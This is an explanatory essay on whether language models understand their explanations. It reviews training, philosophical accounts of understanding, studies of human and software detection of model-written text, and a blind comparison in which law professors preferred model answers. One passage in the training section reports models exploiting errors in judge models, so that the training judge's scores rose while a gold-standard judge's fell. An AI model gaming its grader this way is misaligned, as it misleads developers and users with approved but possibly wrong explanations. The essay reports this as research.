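# Do language models understand the explanations they write?

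## What does it mean to explain something, and to understand it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how the text is likely to continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them every day to find out why a contract clause is void, why a proof works or why ice floats. They usually get back an explanation, meaning text that says why or how something is so, not merely that it is so. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a program that writes such text understands any of it. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "understand" means, since two people can agree on everything a model does and still differ on whether it amounts to understanding.

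It is a fact that ice floats on water. The explanation is that a solid floats when it weighs less than the same volume of the liquid around it, and a litre of ice weighs about 8 percent less than a litre of water because its molecules lock into an open lattice that holds them farther apart than in liquid water. Someone who understands this explanation, unlike someone who knows only the fact, can work out that ice sinks in pure alcohol, which is less dense than ice.

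### How a model writes an explanation

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces don't have to mean anything on their own. The model, a large neural network, converts each number into a vector (a long list of numbers) and then adjusts that vector based on the text before it. The vector for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

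Suppose the text so far is "Ice floats because it is less". The network might give "dense" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over "heavy", "compact" and thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Writing a paragraph about ice takes a hundred or more repetitions.

The probabilities come from training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the network predicts each next token of real texts, and the training software computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that token was "dense" and the network gave it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if the probability was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The software then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats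 this over an enormous amount of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

A network fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering it. Given "Why does ice float?", it may well add a second exam question, because on many web pages one exam question follows another. Developers therefore train it further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, divides this training into three parts: example answers teach form, comparisons between answers teach taste, and rewards from a checking program teach judgment. Paid workers often make the comparisons. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists choosing between answers among the tasks of the workers the company engages. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes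 another open model, the checking software compares a mathematical answer with the known result. It also runs the model's code against a set of tests and gives a reward only if the code passes all of them.

Most explanations fall outside such checks. A program can compare "30.6 metres" with an answer key, but no answer key settles whether a paragraph explains well why ice floats. The reward has to come from people's preferences or from a second language model that acts as judge. In some designs, such as the one in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge model writes out its reasons before it gives a score. Both people and judge models can make errors that the model being trained learns to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments in which models were trained against ordinary judge models, without reasoning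 traces, and also scored by a separate "gold-standard" judge. Scores from the training judge kept rising while scores from the gold-standard judge began to fall. So the training that makes a model's explanations good to read rewards whatever the grader approves of, even though the grader may approve of explanations that are wrong.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to get models to produce a long chain of thought first, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. Olmo 3 has a Think version that writes a trace and an Instruct version that answers directly. On the ice question, a model might write out the two densities, then consider and reject trapped air as the cause, before starting its answer. The trace consists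 of predicted tokens, like everything else the model writes. It can improve the answer because each later token depends on all the text before it, including the trace.

This account of training leaves open what the network computes to predict so well. Keller and Eisenmann call it a misconception that a simple training objective implies simple processing inside the network. They point out that evolution's objectives, survival and reproduction, are equally simple but led to social bonds and the defence of territory.

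### Explaining ice and explaining oneself

A user who has read the answer about ice may ask how the model arrived at it. The model will reply, perhaps saying that it recalled the densities of ice and water and compared them. This reply is a self-explanation, a model's account of how it reached its own answer. We can check the explanation of floating against a physics textbook, but checking the self-explanation requires evidence about what the network computed while it wrote the answer.

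An explanation can be correct about its subject but wrong about how the writer reached the answer, or the other way round. A pupil who has memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 may, when a teacher asks, describe adding seven eights together. The arithmetic is correct, but the pupil didn't get the answer that way. The same question arises for reasoning traces, which look like a record of how a model reached its answer, but we need separate evidence to treat them as one.

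### What "indistinguishable" can mean

People often say that explanations written by models are indistinguishable from those written by humans. This can mean that readers cannot tell which of the two wrote an explanation, that readers rate both kinds equally, or that no statistical test can tell them apart.

Researchers usually test the claim about naming the source by measuring detection accuracy, the share of texts whose source a reader names correctly. When half the texts are by people and half by models, guessing gives 50 percent. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants on news texts written by people and by six models, and found no statistically significant evidence that participants could tell the two apart. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the study used news articles rather than explanations.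 Still, it is typical of the evidence that people have in mind when they use the word.

Whether readers rate two explanations equally is separate from whether they can tell which one a machine wrote. Readers may find both equally clear and useful while knowing which is the machine's. They may also consistently prefer the model's texts, assume that the better writing must be human, and so repeatedly name the wrong source. A study of both questions has to collect guesses and ratings separately, as *LLM or Human?* (2026) did with summaries of research.

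The statistical claim, that no test can tell human texts from model texts better than chance, is by far the strictest. With equal numbers of each, the best possible test identifies the source correctly at a rate of ½ + ½*D*, where *D* measures how far the two distributions of texts differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The claim therefore requires *D* to be zero, and in at least one genre it is far from zero. Using the frequencies of various grammatical features, the classifier in *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted reports by students, experts and models with 99.46 percent accuracy. It never mistook a student report from before the arrival of language models for a model's work. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) suggests a reason why such tests succeed: texts by models resemble one another more than texts by people do.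 A reader with only one page may have no way of seeing this, because it is a property of a whole collection.

*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), however, argues that accurate detection is impossible in many practical cases, partly because there is no agreed definition of a model's text once people have contributed to it. The 99.46 percent figure does not refute this, since it comes from one narrow genre in which the researchers knew where their reference texts came from.

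If no test could tell the two kinds of text apart, readers who did not know the source could not either, and on average they would rate both kinds the same. The reverse does not follow, because a simple count of grammatical features can distinguish texts that readers cannot tell apart at all.

Without further argument, evidence that a text is indistinguishable from a person's, in any of the three senses, isn't evidence that whatever produced it understands it. A photocopy of a page from a physics textbook would pass in all three senses, because a person wrote the words, but no one thinks the photocopier understands physics.

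### Two systems that predict a fall

Philosophers often begin from the everyday idea that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected. James Woodward makes this more precise by saying that someone who understands a system can answer questions about what would happen if things were different, such as what ice would do in alcohol. In *Machine understanding*, a review by specialists in psychology, philosophy and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) ask what this idea means when applied to machines.

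The question has the form "Does S understand T?", and both S and T need to be specified. S might be language models in general, one particular trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person who writes its prompts. T might be the English sentence "ice floats", buoyancy, or the molecular structure of water. A system could understand one of these and not the others, but people often argue about whether "AI understands" without specifying which they mean.

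They then imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances for one second, two seconds and so on, and reads off the entry. EQUATION computes

*d* = 0.5 × *g* × *t*²

where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For one second it gives 4.9 metres, for two seconds 19.6, for three 44.1. The formula leaves out air resistance, which slows real objects, while LOOK-UP's entries come from real falls and have the air already in them. So on a test made up of times in the table, LOOK-UP can do better. In the example, which is invented, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent right and EQUATION 76 percent.

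Two scientists look at these scores. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode concludes that EQUATION does, because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only a list. They agree on the scores and on how the programs work, and running the same test again would not change either one's mind. They disagree about how the scores relate to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks performing well is at least part of what it is to understand, just as scoring more goals is what it is to win a football match. Dr Decode thinks performance is only evidence of understanding, in the way that having most of the ball is evidence that a team is winning.

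### Inside the system, or in what it can do

Dr Decode thinks understanding consists in what a system represents or computes internally. This is a model-based account, where "model" means an internal model of the subject, not a language model. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a version in which a system understands a property of something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects stably to the thing itself and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks present systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

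Accounts of this type easily explain what LOOK-UP lacks. But it is hard to specify which internal properties count, and the methods for finding them are indirect and sometimes unreliable. An internal model may also fail to guide behavior. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

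An ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do. Its precursors include Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, and Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both. Someone can hold this account without accepting Dr Benchmark's verdict. When asked about 2.5 seconds, a time that is not in the table, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP gives no answer. Someone who thinks the ability that matters is handling new cases will therefore rank EQUATION higher, without looking inside either program. So the two accounts can agree on this example, and Dr Benchmark's verdict rests on a test that used only times in the table.

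The two accounts disagree again if the table grows. If LOOK-UP has an entry for every hundredth of a second up to a minute, 6,000 entries in all, it can now answer a question about 2.5 seconds. On a model-based account, the longer table understands no more than the shorter one. On an ability-based account, we must either accept that it understands more or find a harder question, such as how far the object would fall on the Moon. Two famous thought experiments raise the same problem. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions without knowing the language. Ned Block imagined a machine that mimics intelligence with look-up tables.

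The main lasting difficulty for ability-based accounts of understanding is that an ability covers indefinitely many cases, while a test covers only some. Performance can also mislead when someone has optimized a system for the measure being used, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The risk is serious when readers rate language models' explanations, because developers train the models on approval, which is also what the ratings measure.

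### Where it came from, and what it is like

Chen and colleagues describe two further requirements that one could add to either account. One is the right causal history. Suppose an image classifier sorts a picture into "class 949". On this view, that is a judgment about strawberries because the training pictures in the class were of strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. The chain is longer for a language model, since people saw ice and wrote about it, and the model learned from what they wrote. People disagree about whether such an indirect link is enough.

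In the falling-objects example, this requirement partly favours LOOK-UP. If its entries are real measurements, it has a direct link to actual falls through air, though perhaps only enough to understand those falls and not gravity. The example leaves out where EQUATION came from.

The other requirement is subjective experience. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a girl of 13 hears from her mother that she has no idea what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, even if she can use the word correctly. The requirement has some appeal for understanding love or grief, but less for understanding ice. Still, some philosophers hold that consciously imagining a thing adds something even in science. For example, a person may know that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth and grasp it quite differently after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn.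 The requirement does not separate LOOK-UP from EQUATION, and there is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so in practice it is very hard to apply to a machine.

Understanding also comes in degrees on all of these views. On a model-based account, a system has some understanding of why ice floats if it can derive this from the densities of ice and water, and more if it can also derive those densities from the lattice.

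Chen and colleagues do not choose between the accounts, but they advise saying which one you are using before drawing conclusions from a score. Their example is the bar exam, on which GPT-4, now an old model, scored in the top 10 percent. Examiners accept such a score from a law student because people who can pass the exam can usually also handle a case that was not on it. This is a fact about people, and someone has to establish separately that it holds for a model, whether the model has passed an exam or written a correct paragraph about ice.

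## Can readers tell a model's explanation from a person's?

Most readers do little better than chance at telling whether a person or a model wrote a single text. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested this with text, images and voices, and that gave 34 estimates of detection accuracy, 24 of them for text. Ramos calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for each estimate, which is the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. Only two of the 24 intervals for text were entirely above 50 percent.

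Hardly any of the studies set out to test explanations as such, but several used texts that experts write to inform, instruct or examine people:

| Text | Readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 54% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions on medical imaging | 128 medical students and physicians | not above chance |
| Reports on MRI scans of the lower spine | 5 medical professionals, some of them radiologists | 78% |
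| Excerpts in the style of German theses | 63 university lecturers | 57% on machine texts, 64% on human ones |
| Answers to mental-health questions sent to a newspaper | 45 psychologists and psychotherapists | no significant difference from chance |
| Twelve-week half-marathon training plans | 6 runners and coaches | 67% |

The newspaper answers are the closest to explanations so far, since people who write in about a mental-health problem usually want to know why it happens and what to do. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) cites an experiment by Yeadon and colleagues that comes closer still, in which people read short essays answering physics questions and could not tell which ones a machine had written.

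Nearly all the readers in the table know the subject of the texts, but that seems to have helped them very little. A surgeon can tell whether two manuscripts get the surgery right, but if both do, the surgeon can't use this knowledge to tell which one a model wrote.

Of the two text estimates that exceed 50 percent, one is for stories in Hungarian, which 576 readers judged correctly 66 percent of the time. The other comes from a study in which 21 women conversed with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. Accuracy was 85 percent when the experimenters had told participants beforehand that the partner might be a chatbot, and 52 percent when they had not. With so few participants, the size of the gap is very uncertain, and people in a conversation can ask questions, which readers of a text cannot do. Higher accuracy after a warning would still matter, because almost every detection study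 tells readers in its instructions that some of the texts come from a machine.

In ordinary life people get no such instructions. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked at 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that 4.4 percent raised the suspicion that AI had written the book. The figure was 35 percent for books about generative AI and no more than 6 percent in any other category. Nobody knows how many of these suspicions were correct, but they seem to depend partly on whether the book's subject makes the reader think of AI.

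### Why "no better than chance" is a weak result

"No better than chance" usually means that a study failed to rule out guessing, and a small study fails to rule out many other things as well. Take the 20 surgeons who scored 54 percent. Ramos used the Wilson interval, whose two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed accuracy, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With *p* = 0.54 and *n* = 20 the middle of the interval is 0.534 and each arm is 0.200 long, so it runs from about 33 percent to about 73 percent. The surgeons' true accuracy may be 50 percent. It may also be 70 percent, which would make them fairly useful detectors. The result is compatible with both.

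The *n* in this calculation is the number of reviewers, not the number of judgments they made, because most of the studies reported only pooled accuracy. This makes it very hard for small studies to show that reviewers did better than chance. Twenty reviewers would have to average about 72 percent for the whole interval to lie above 50, and with fewer than four reviewers even a perfect score isn't enough. In one study, two raters sorted personal statements from applicants to a physical therapy program. They scored 97 and 99 percent and agreed almost completely, yet their interval begins at about 33 percent. Two poetry experts who both correctly identified a machine's poem are also counted among the 22 text estimates whose intervals don't lie above chance. So "2 of 24" partly reflects how few people took part in these studies.

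Counting every judgment has the opposite problem, because it can make a result look more precise than it is. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), two groups wrote opinion pieces with the same chatbot, after Tabach warned one group that detection software would scan their work. The study therefore doesn't test whether readers can tell people from machines. The 251 judges made 1,999 choices between paired pieces, each time picking the one they thought a human wrote, and chose one group's pieces 54.13 percent of the time. This is almost the surgeons' figure, but the interval runs from 52 to 56 percent and excludes chance. That interval is probably too narrow, since the choices involved only 41 documents, and one document that sounds very human affects many choices. A quiz by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) is a more extreme case. Nearly 1,500 responses gave an average of 59.87 percent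 at telling real openings of news stories from ChatGPT's, but there were only five openings, so the average is precise for those five and is weak evidence about others.

The JudgeGPT study by Loth and colleagues can't support a conclusion as strong as "humans cannot tell." It collected 2,318 judgments on news, many more than the surgeons' study, but about 98 percent of its texts came from machines. If the judgments were spread evenly, only about 46 of them concerned a text by a person, which is very few to compare with the rest. The models are also old by now, the newest being GPT-4o. And participants who reported more familiarity with fake news judged the source more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35.

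To show that readers can't tell the difference, a study needs an equivalence test. The researchers must first choose a margin around 50 percent accuracy that is too small to matter, say 5 points either way. They then have to reject both the hypothesis that accuracy is 55 percent or more and the hypothesis that it is 45 percent or less. At the usual 5 percent level, this means checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for accuracy fits between those limits. The surgeons' interval does not come close to fitting. If true accuracy is exactly 50 percent, a study needs about 860 independent judgments to have an 80 percent chance of passing, and more if the same readers and texts recur, as they always do. The researchers also need to justify the margin, since a reader who is right about single texts 55 percent of the time, with independent errors, would be right 84 percent of the time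 by majority over 101 texts from the same source.

### Scores below 50 percent

An equivalence test has a lower limit because people who are reliably wrong can tell the texts apart. In an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, readers identified the source of poems correctly only 46.6 percent of the time. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* points out that these readers noticed a difference but reversed the labels. Porter and Machery think the readers attributed the machine's poems to people because they were simple, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

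A low score on machine texts alone doesn't show whether readers can tell them from human ones. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that participants correctly identified the source of truthful machine-generated texts 44.6 percent of the time, which it describes as below chance. But someone who notices no difference and answers "human" to nearly everything will also score badly on machine texts, and very well on human ones, so we need both scores. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that readers correctly identified 67.3 percent of the human posts but only 43.0 percent of the posts that a model had altered. They called altered posts "human" and "AI" about equally often, but called human posts "human" three times as often as "AI". So readers could distinguish the two slightly, but they leaned towards answering "human".

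### Readers who write with models

An average near 50 percent can also hide a few readers who are very good. If nineteen readers guess and the twentieth is always right, the group averages 52.5 percent, which most studies would report as chance.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found people who can tell model-written text from human writing. They hired five freelancers with varied backgrounds to read 60 nonfiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, and identify which were which. Four did badly, but the fifth, who edited model-written text every day, was nearly perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four did about as well on the same articles. One of the first five readers might have scored well by luck, but four more chosen for their background rather than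 their scores would be unlikely to repeat it.

The texts suited this question well. The human articles, each under 1,000 words, came from eight American publications, including Scientific American, Discover and National Geographic, so some of them must have contained a fair amount of explanation. A model wrote a counterpart to each article, given its title and subtitle, a target length and the name of the publication. Readers saw the articles in random order, did not know about the pairing and got no feedback on their answers.

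In the first batch, the four readers who rarely or never wrote with models correctly identified 57 percent of the machine-written articles, but they also mistook about 52 percent of the human-written ones for machine writing, though their confidence averaged 4.03 on a scale of 1 to 5. The five readers who frequently used models identified 93 percent of the machine-written articles and misjudged 3 percent of the human-written ones.

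The five frequent users then judged four more batches of 60 articles, each with a different kind of AI article: articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased articles by GPT-4o, articles by OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro, and "humanized" articles by o1-pro. For the last batch, the researchers collected the clues the readers had been using and instructed the model to avoid them. Across all five batches, the majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, an o1-pro article judged to be human-written.

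The readers mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53 percent of their explanations. Models overused words such as "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure came next at 36 percent, with patterns such as lists of exactly three things and "not only ... but also". Grammar followed at 25 percent and originality at 24. Quotations came up in 22 percent, because the experts quoted in a machine's article tend to sound alike. One reader noticed the names in the models' articles. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in about 63 percent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 percent of Claude's. The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they mistakenly treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine. They also expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the opposite was true.

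The individual results are less impressive than the vote. One of the five readers detected only 17 percent of the machine articles in the o1-pro batch and none in the humanized batch, because they had come to treat contractions and slang as proof of a human author. Another mislabeled 30 percent of the human articles in the Claude batch as machine-written. The vote worked because the five relied on different cues and made different mistakes. A teacher or editor who has used ChatGPT for a year shouldn't assume they could match the vote's accuracy alone.

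The skill also doesn't carry over to every kind of text. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) found no apparent relation between how much readers used AI and how well they spotted machine translations of literature. This may be because a translation takes its names, quotations and structure from the original text, which removes several of the cues that Russell's readers used.

A more recent test suggests that a practiced reader can still tell a model's writing from a person's in some academic prose, though only one reader took part. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), that reader judged 120 introductions to research articles, half of them by Claude, and was right about 108, with six errors on each kind. The reader knew about the research but not who wrote each introduction or how many were by Claude.

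### Software

Detection programs used to be worse than the good readers. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the commercial detector GPTZero caught 47 percent of the humanized articles, the open-source Binoculars caught 7 percent, and the standard version of Pangram, another commercial product, caught 90 percent. The researchers also asked GPT-4o and o1 whether a machine had written each article, and both did poorly on the humanized ones.

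Current models are far better at recognizing machine-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested them on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including news, student essays, fiction and academic writing. With a plain prompt and no tools, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o from 2024 labeled the prose correctly only 55 percent of the time, about as well as an inexperienced person. One author works for Pangram Labs, which has an interest in the result, although finding that a general-purpose chatbot matches the company's product does little to promote it.

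Both kinds of software have more trouble with texts that a person writes and a model then polishes. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on the smaller sample, detected a model's involvement in 81 percent of such texts. Some of the misses are hardly errors, since the lightest edits changed a median of 2 percent of the words. An explanation that an expert drafts and a model tidies up may not have a single correct label.

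The differences behind these scores can be large, at least in short essays. Kendro and colleagues compared 120 essays by four versions of ChatGPT with 240 by people on the same question, using six measures of vocabulary, such as how soon a word recurs. The two sets differed on all six, and the two newest versions differed more from the human writers than the older ones did. The human writers did not differ significantly among themselves by education or by whether English was their first language. Readers kept failing to notice the differences between model and human writing even as the models improved.

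### The New York Times quiz

According to Tures, in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of the New York Times published "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans? Take Our Quiz" on March 9, 2026. The quiz showed five pairs of short passages, each with an excerpt from a well-known author and a passage by Claude Opus 4.5, and asked which read better. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that more than 86,000 people took the quiz and that 54 percent preferred the AI passages. Many people that month took the quiz as proof that readers could no longer tell AI writing from human writing.

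The quiz asked readers which passage they preferred, so it did not measure how accurately they could detect AI writing. The total also obscures how much the results varied by pair. According to *Problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude won clearly only against Carl Sagan, in the science-writing pair, with a 65 percent share. Its share was 50 percent against Cormac McCarthy, 49 against Ursula K. Le Guin, 48 against the poet Elizabeth Bishop and 44 against Hilary Mantel.

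That pair is the closest the quiz comes to explanatory prose, but the two passages explain different things. Sagan argues that science is a source of spirituality, while Claude's passage describes how the calcium in our bones formed in stars. The newspaper had given Claude the original and asked for its own version in its own voice, and Claude changed the point as well as the wording. Readers may have preferred Claude's subject to Sagan's, but we can't tell from one pair.

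Read suggests that preference tests of this kind may actually measure detection. People tend to favor whatever they believe a human wrote, so on this view they first guess from the style which passage is the human's and then prefer it. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, reports on an experiment with fiction that fits the claim that people favor what they believe is human writing. Readers often rated the machine's stories higher, but only until they learned who had written them. The quiz can't confirm that people guess the author before choosing, because it didn't include a question about which passage they thought was the machine's.

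FlowingData (2026), a site about data and design, noted that the passages were isolated and needed no sustained coherence, and that longer ones would probably have favored the human writers. This is plausible, since a longer text reveals more of a writer's habits. But the 20 surgeons read manuscripts of about 2,500 words and still scored only 54 percent. More text helps readers who know what to look for, but it may not help others.

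### Where the claim holds

People with little experience of writing with models usually can't tell a model's explanation from a person's when they see only one explanation, even if they are experts in the subject. The evidence is strongest for short texts whose fixed format leaves little room for a personal style, such as the exam questions, where 128 people took part. It is weaker for long technical texts, where the studies are too small to rule out moderate skill, and the five readers of MRI reports may well have had some.

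A panel of readers who write with models all the time can tell a model's text from a person's, at least in popular nonfiction of up to 1,000 words. Whether such a panel would do as well against the models of late 2026 is unknown, since the newest model that Russell's readers faced was o1-pro. Some people can probably still tell, given how the reader of the research introductions did. Software can tell the two apart with very few errors when the text is complete and no person has edited it, so a reader's failure to notice a difference mostly reflects the reader's limits.

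## How do the explanations rate against those of human experts?

Experts who judge short explanations without knowing who wrote them often prefer a model's to a fellow expert's. The most detailed evidence comes from contract law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had professors choose between other professors' answers and those of two models. The team chose law because many legal questions have no single correct answer. "Two opposing arguments can both be good," says Sarath Sanga of Yale, one of the researchers, in Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*.

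### Sixteen professors and forty questions

The researchers invited all sixty professors who had taught first-year contracts from a particular casebook in the previous four years, and sixteen took part. Each submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose forty of these, ten from each of four categories: what a case or statute says, what a doctrine means, how the law applies to invented facts, and why a rule exists.

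In one of the invented cases, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. Can the winner insist on the prize? Answering well requires working out how the rules on withdrawing an offer apply when people can accept it only by finishing a task and have already begun.

Each professor then answered ten questions that other people had written, spending no more than about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered all forty. NotebookLM is a Google product that runs largely on the same model but looks up passages in documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook. The researchers told both to write 50 to 108 words per answer, the range that covered the middle half of the professors' sample answers. They made the formatting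 consistent but kept phrases like "great question", which the professors had also used.

Finally, the professors read questions that each had two anonymous answers, neither of them their own, and picked the answer they would rather give a student. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could flag either answer as harmful to learning. They made 2,918 choices, including some between answers from the two models.

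The models won 75.33 percent of their comparisons with professors. All sixteen judges preferred the models overall, though one chose them in only 56 percent of cases. The best professor won 51.15 percent of comparisons with the models, and the worst won 2.96 percent. When the researchers combined all the choices into a single ranking, the best professor came second, between Gemini and NotebookLM.

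On average, 3.53 percent of the judges who saw a model's answer flagged it as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.06 percent for a professor's answer. Rates for individual professors ranged from 1.00 to 39.75 percent, and the best of them had a lower rate than either model.

The models' advantage hardly depended on the type of question. Gemini won 77.17 percent of comparisons on questions about cases and statutes and 74.24 percent on questions about invented facts, which can't be answered from memory alone. The casebook didn't visibly help NotebookLM, which lost to plain Gemini 58 percent of the time even on questions that the casebook answers.

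Salinas and colleagues also argue that the judges shared a professional standard, because they agreed with one another more than their common preference for the models required. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the baseline is the least agreement arithmetically possible given how often the model won. Chance is a fairer baseline. Two judges who each independently pick Gemini's answer 76 percent of the time will agree in 0.76² + 0.24², or 64 percent, of cases. Actual agreement was clearly above chance only on policy, where it was about 77 percent, compared with 65 percent on doctrine and invented facts and 68 percent on cases and statutes.

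### Did the models win on style?

Developers train models to write answers that people approve of, so the professors may have preferred the way the models wrote to what they wrote. To test this, the researchers scored every answer on seven features that software can measure without regard to meaning: length, readability, structure, legal references, confidence of tone, signs of nuance, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. They then fitted a formula to the judges' choices, in outline

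ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b*₁Δ₁ + *b*₂Δ₂ + … + *b*₇Δ₇

where *P* is the probability that a judge prefers the first answer, each Δ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each *b* is the weight of that feature in the judges' choices.

Length had the largest weight, 0.634. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. Readability, as measured by the standard formula for reading ease, counted against an answer, so it does not explain why the models won. Teaching devices also counted against an answer, and the other four features made no significant difference.

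The researchers then used the formula to predict how often a model would win based on these features alone. They sorted the comparisons into ten groups by predicted win rate and compared each group's prediction with the actual result. The models won more often than predicted, so the seven features did not explain the whole preference. The gap was especially large in the group where the features favored the models least.

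This rules out the simplest explanation, that the professors were just choosing longer answers, but it doesn't rule out style altogether. Two answers can have the same scores on all seven features while one orders its points better or flows more smoothly. Salinas and colleagues think the remaining advantage plausibly comes from content, but the data can't confirm this because nobody graded the answers separately for legal accuracy. The test may also overstate the effect of style, since the professors may have preferred a longer answer because it included an exception that the shorter one left out. A more direct test would be to have one person rewrite all the answers in the same voice and then repeat the comparison.

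### How far the law result goes

The professors wrote quickly and mostly from memory, much as they would answer questions in office hours, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well they could write with more time and reference material. Unfamiliar topics don't explain their losses, because the result barely changed when the researchers left out the 14 of the professors' 153 answers that were on subjects the writer did not teach or had to look up.

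The study also covers only one first-year course and answers of about 90 words. Of the sixteen volunteers, 38 percent came from top-ranked schools, compared with 22 percent of the sixty people invited. The professors judged the answers in August 2025, so they saw no answers from 2026 models.

To rank newer models, the researchers used another model, Llama-4 Maverick, to judge 42,652 further comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every model beat the professors on average. The researchers had first checked Maverick against the human judges and found that it sided with the majority about as often as the most typical professor did. This is limited evidence that Maverick judges well, because the professors usually favored the model's answer over a colleague's. A judge that always picked the model's answer, without reading either one, would also have agreed with most of the majorities.

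### Advice, medicine and research summaries

Much older models got similar results in medicine. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, includes a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in which clinicians compared answers by physicians and ChatGPT to 195 patient questions from an online forum. They preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6 percent of evaluations, a slightly higher rate than the law professors gave to far stronger models two years later. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the fields and the human competitors differ, but such rates don't seem to be a good gauge of how capable a model is. Similarly, in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 both beat the highest-rated replies on Reddit, but the older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on most dimensions. Raters also recognized the models' replies as AI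 more readily, but still preferred them.

One reason may be that judges reward warmth as well as substance. In the Ayers study, clinicians rated 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the physicians'. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked licensed psychologists and psychotherapists to rate psychological advice separately on several qualities. AI-generated advice had 1.79 times the odds of a better rating for emotional empathy (95 percent interval 1.1 to 2.93) and a similar advantage for motivational empathy. The difference in scientific quality, the rating closest to whether an explanation is right, was not statistically significant. The clinicians preferred the AI advice overall, but this study gives little reason to think they did so because its science was better.

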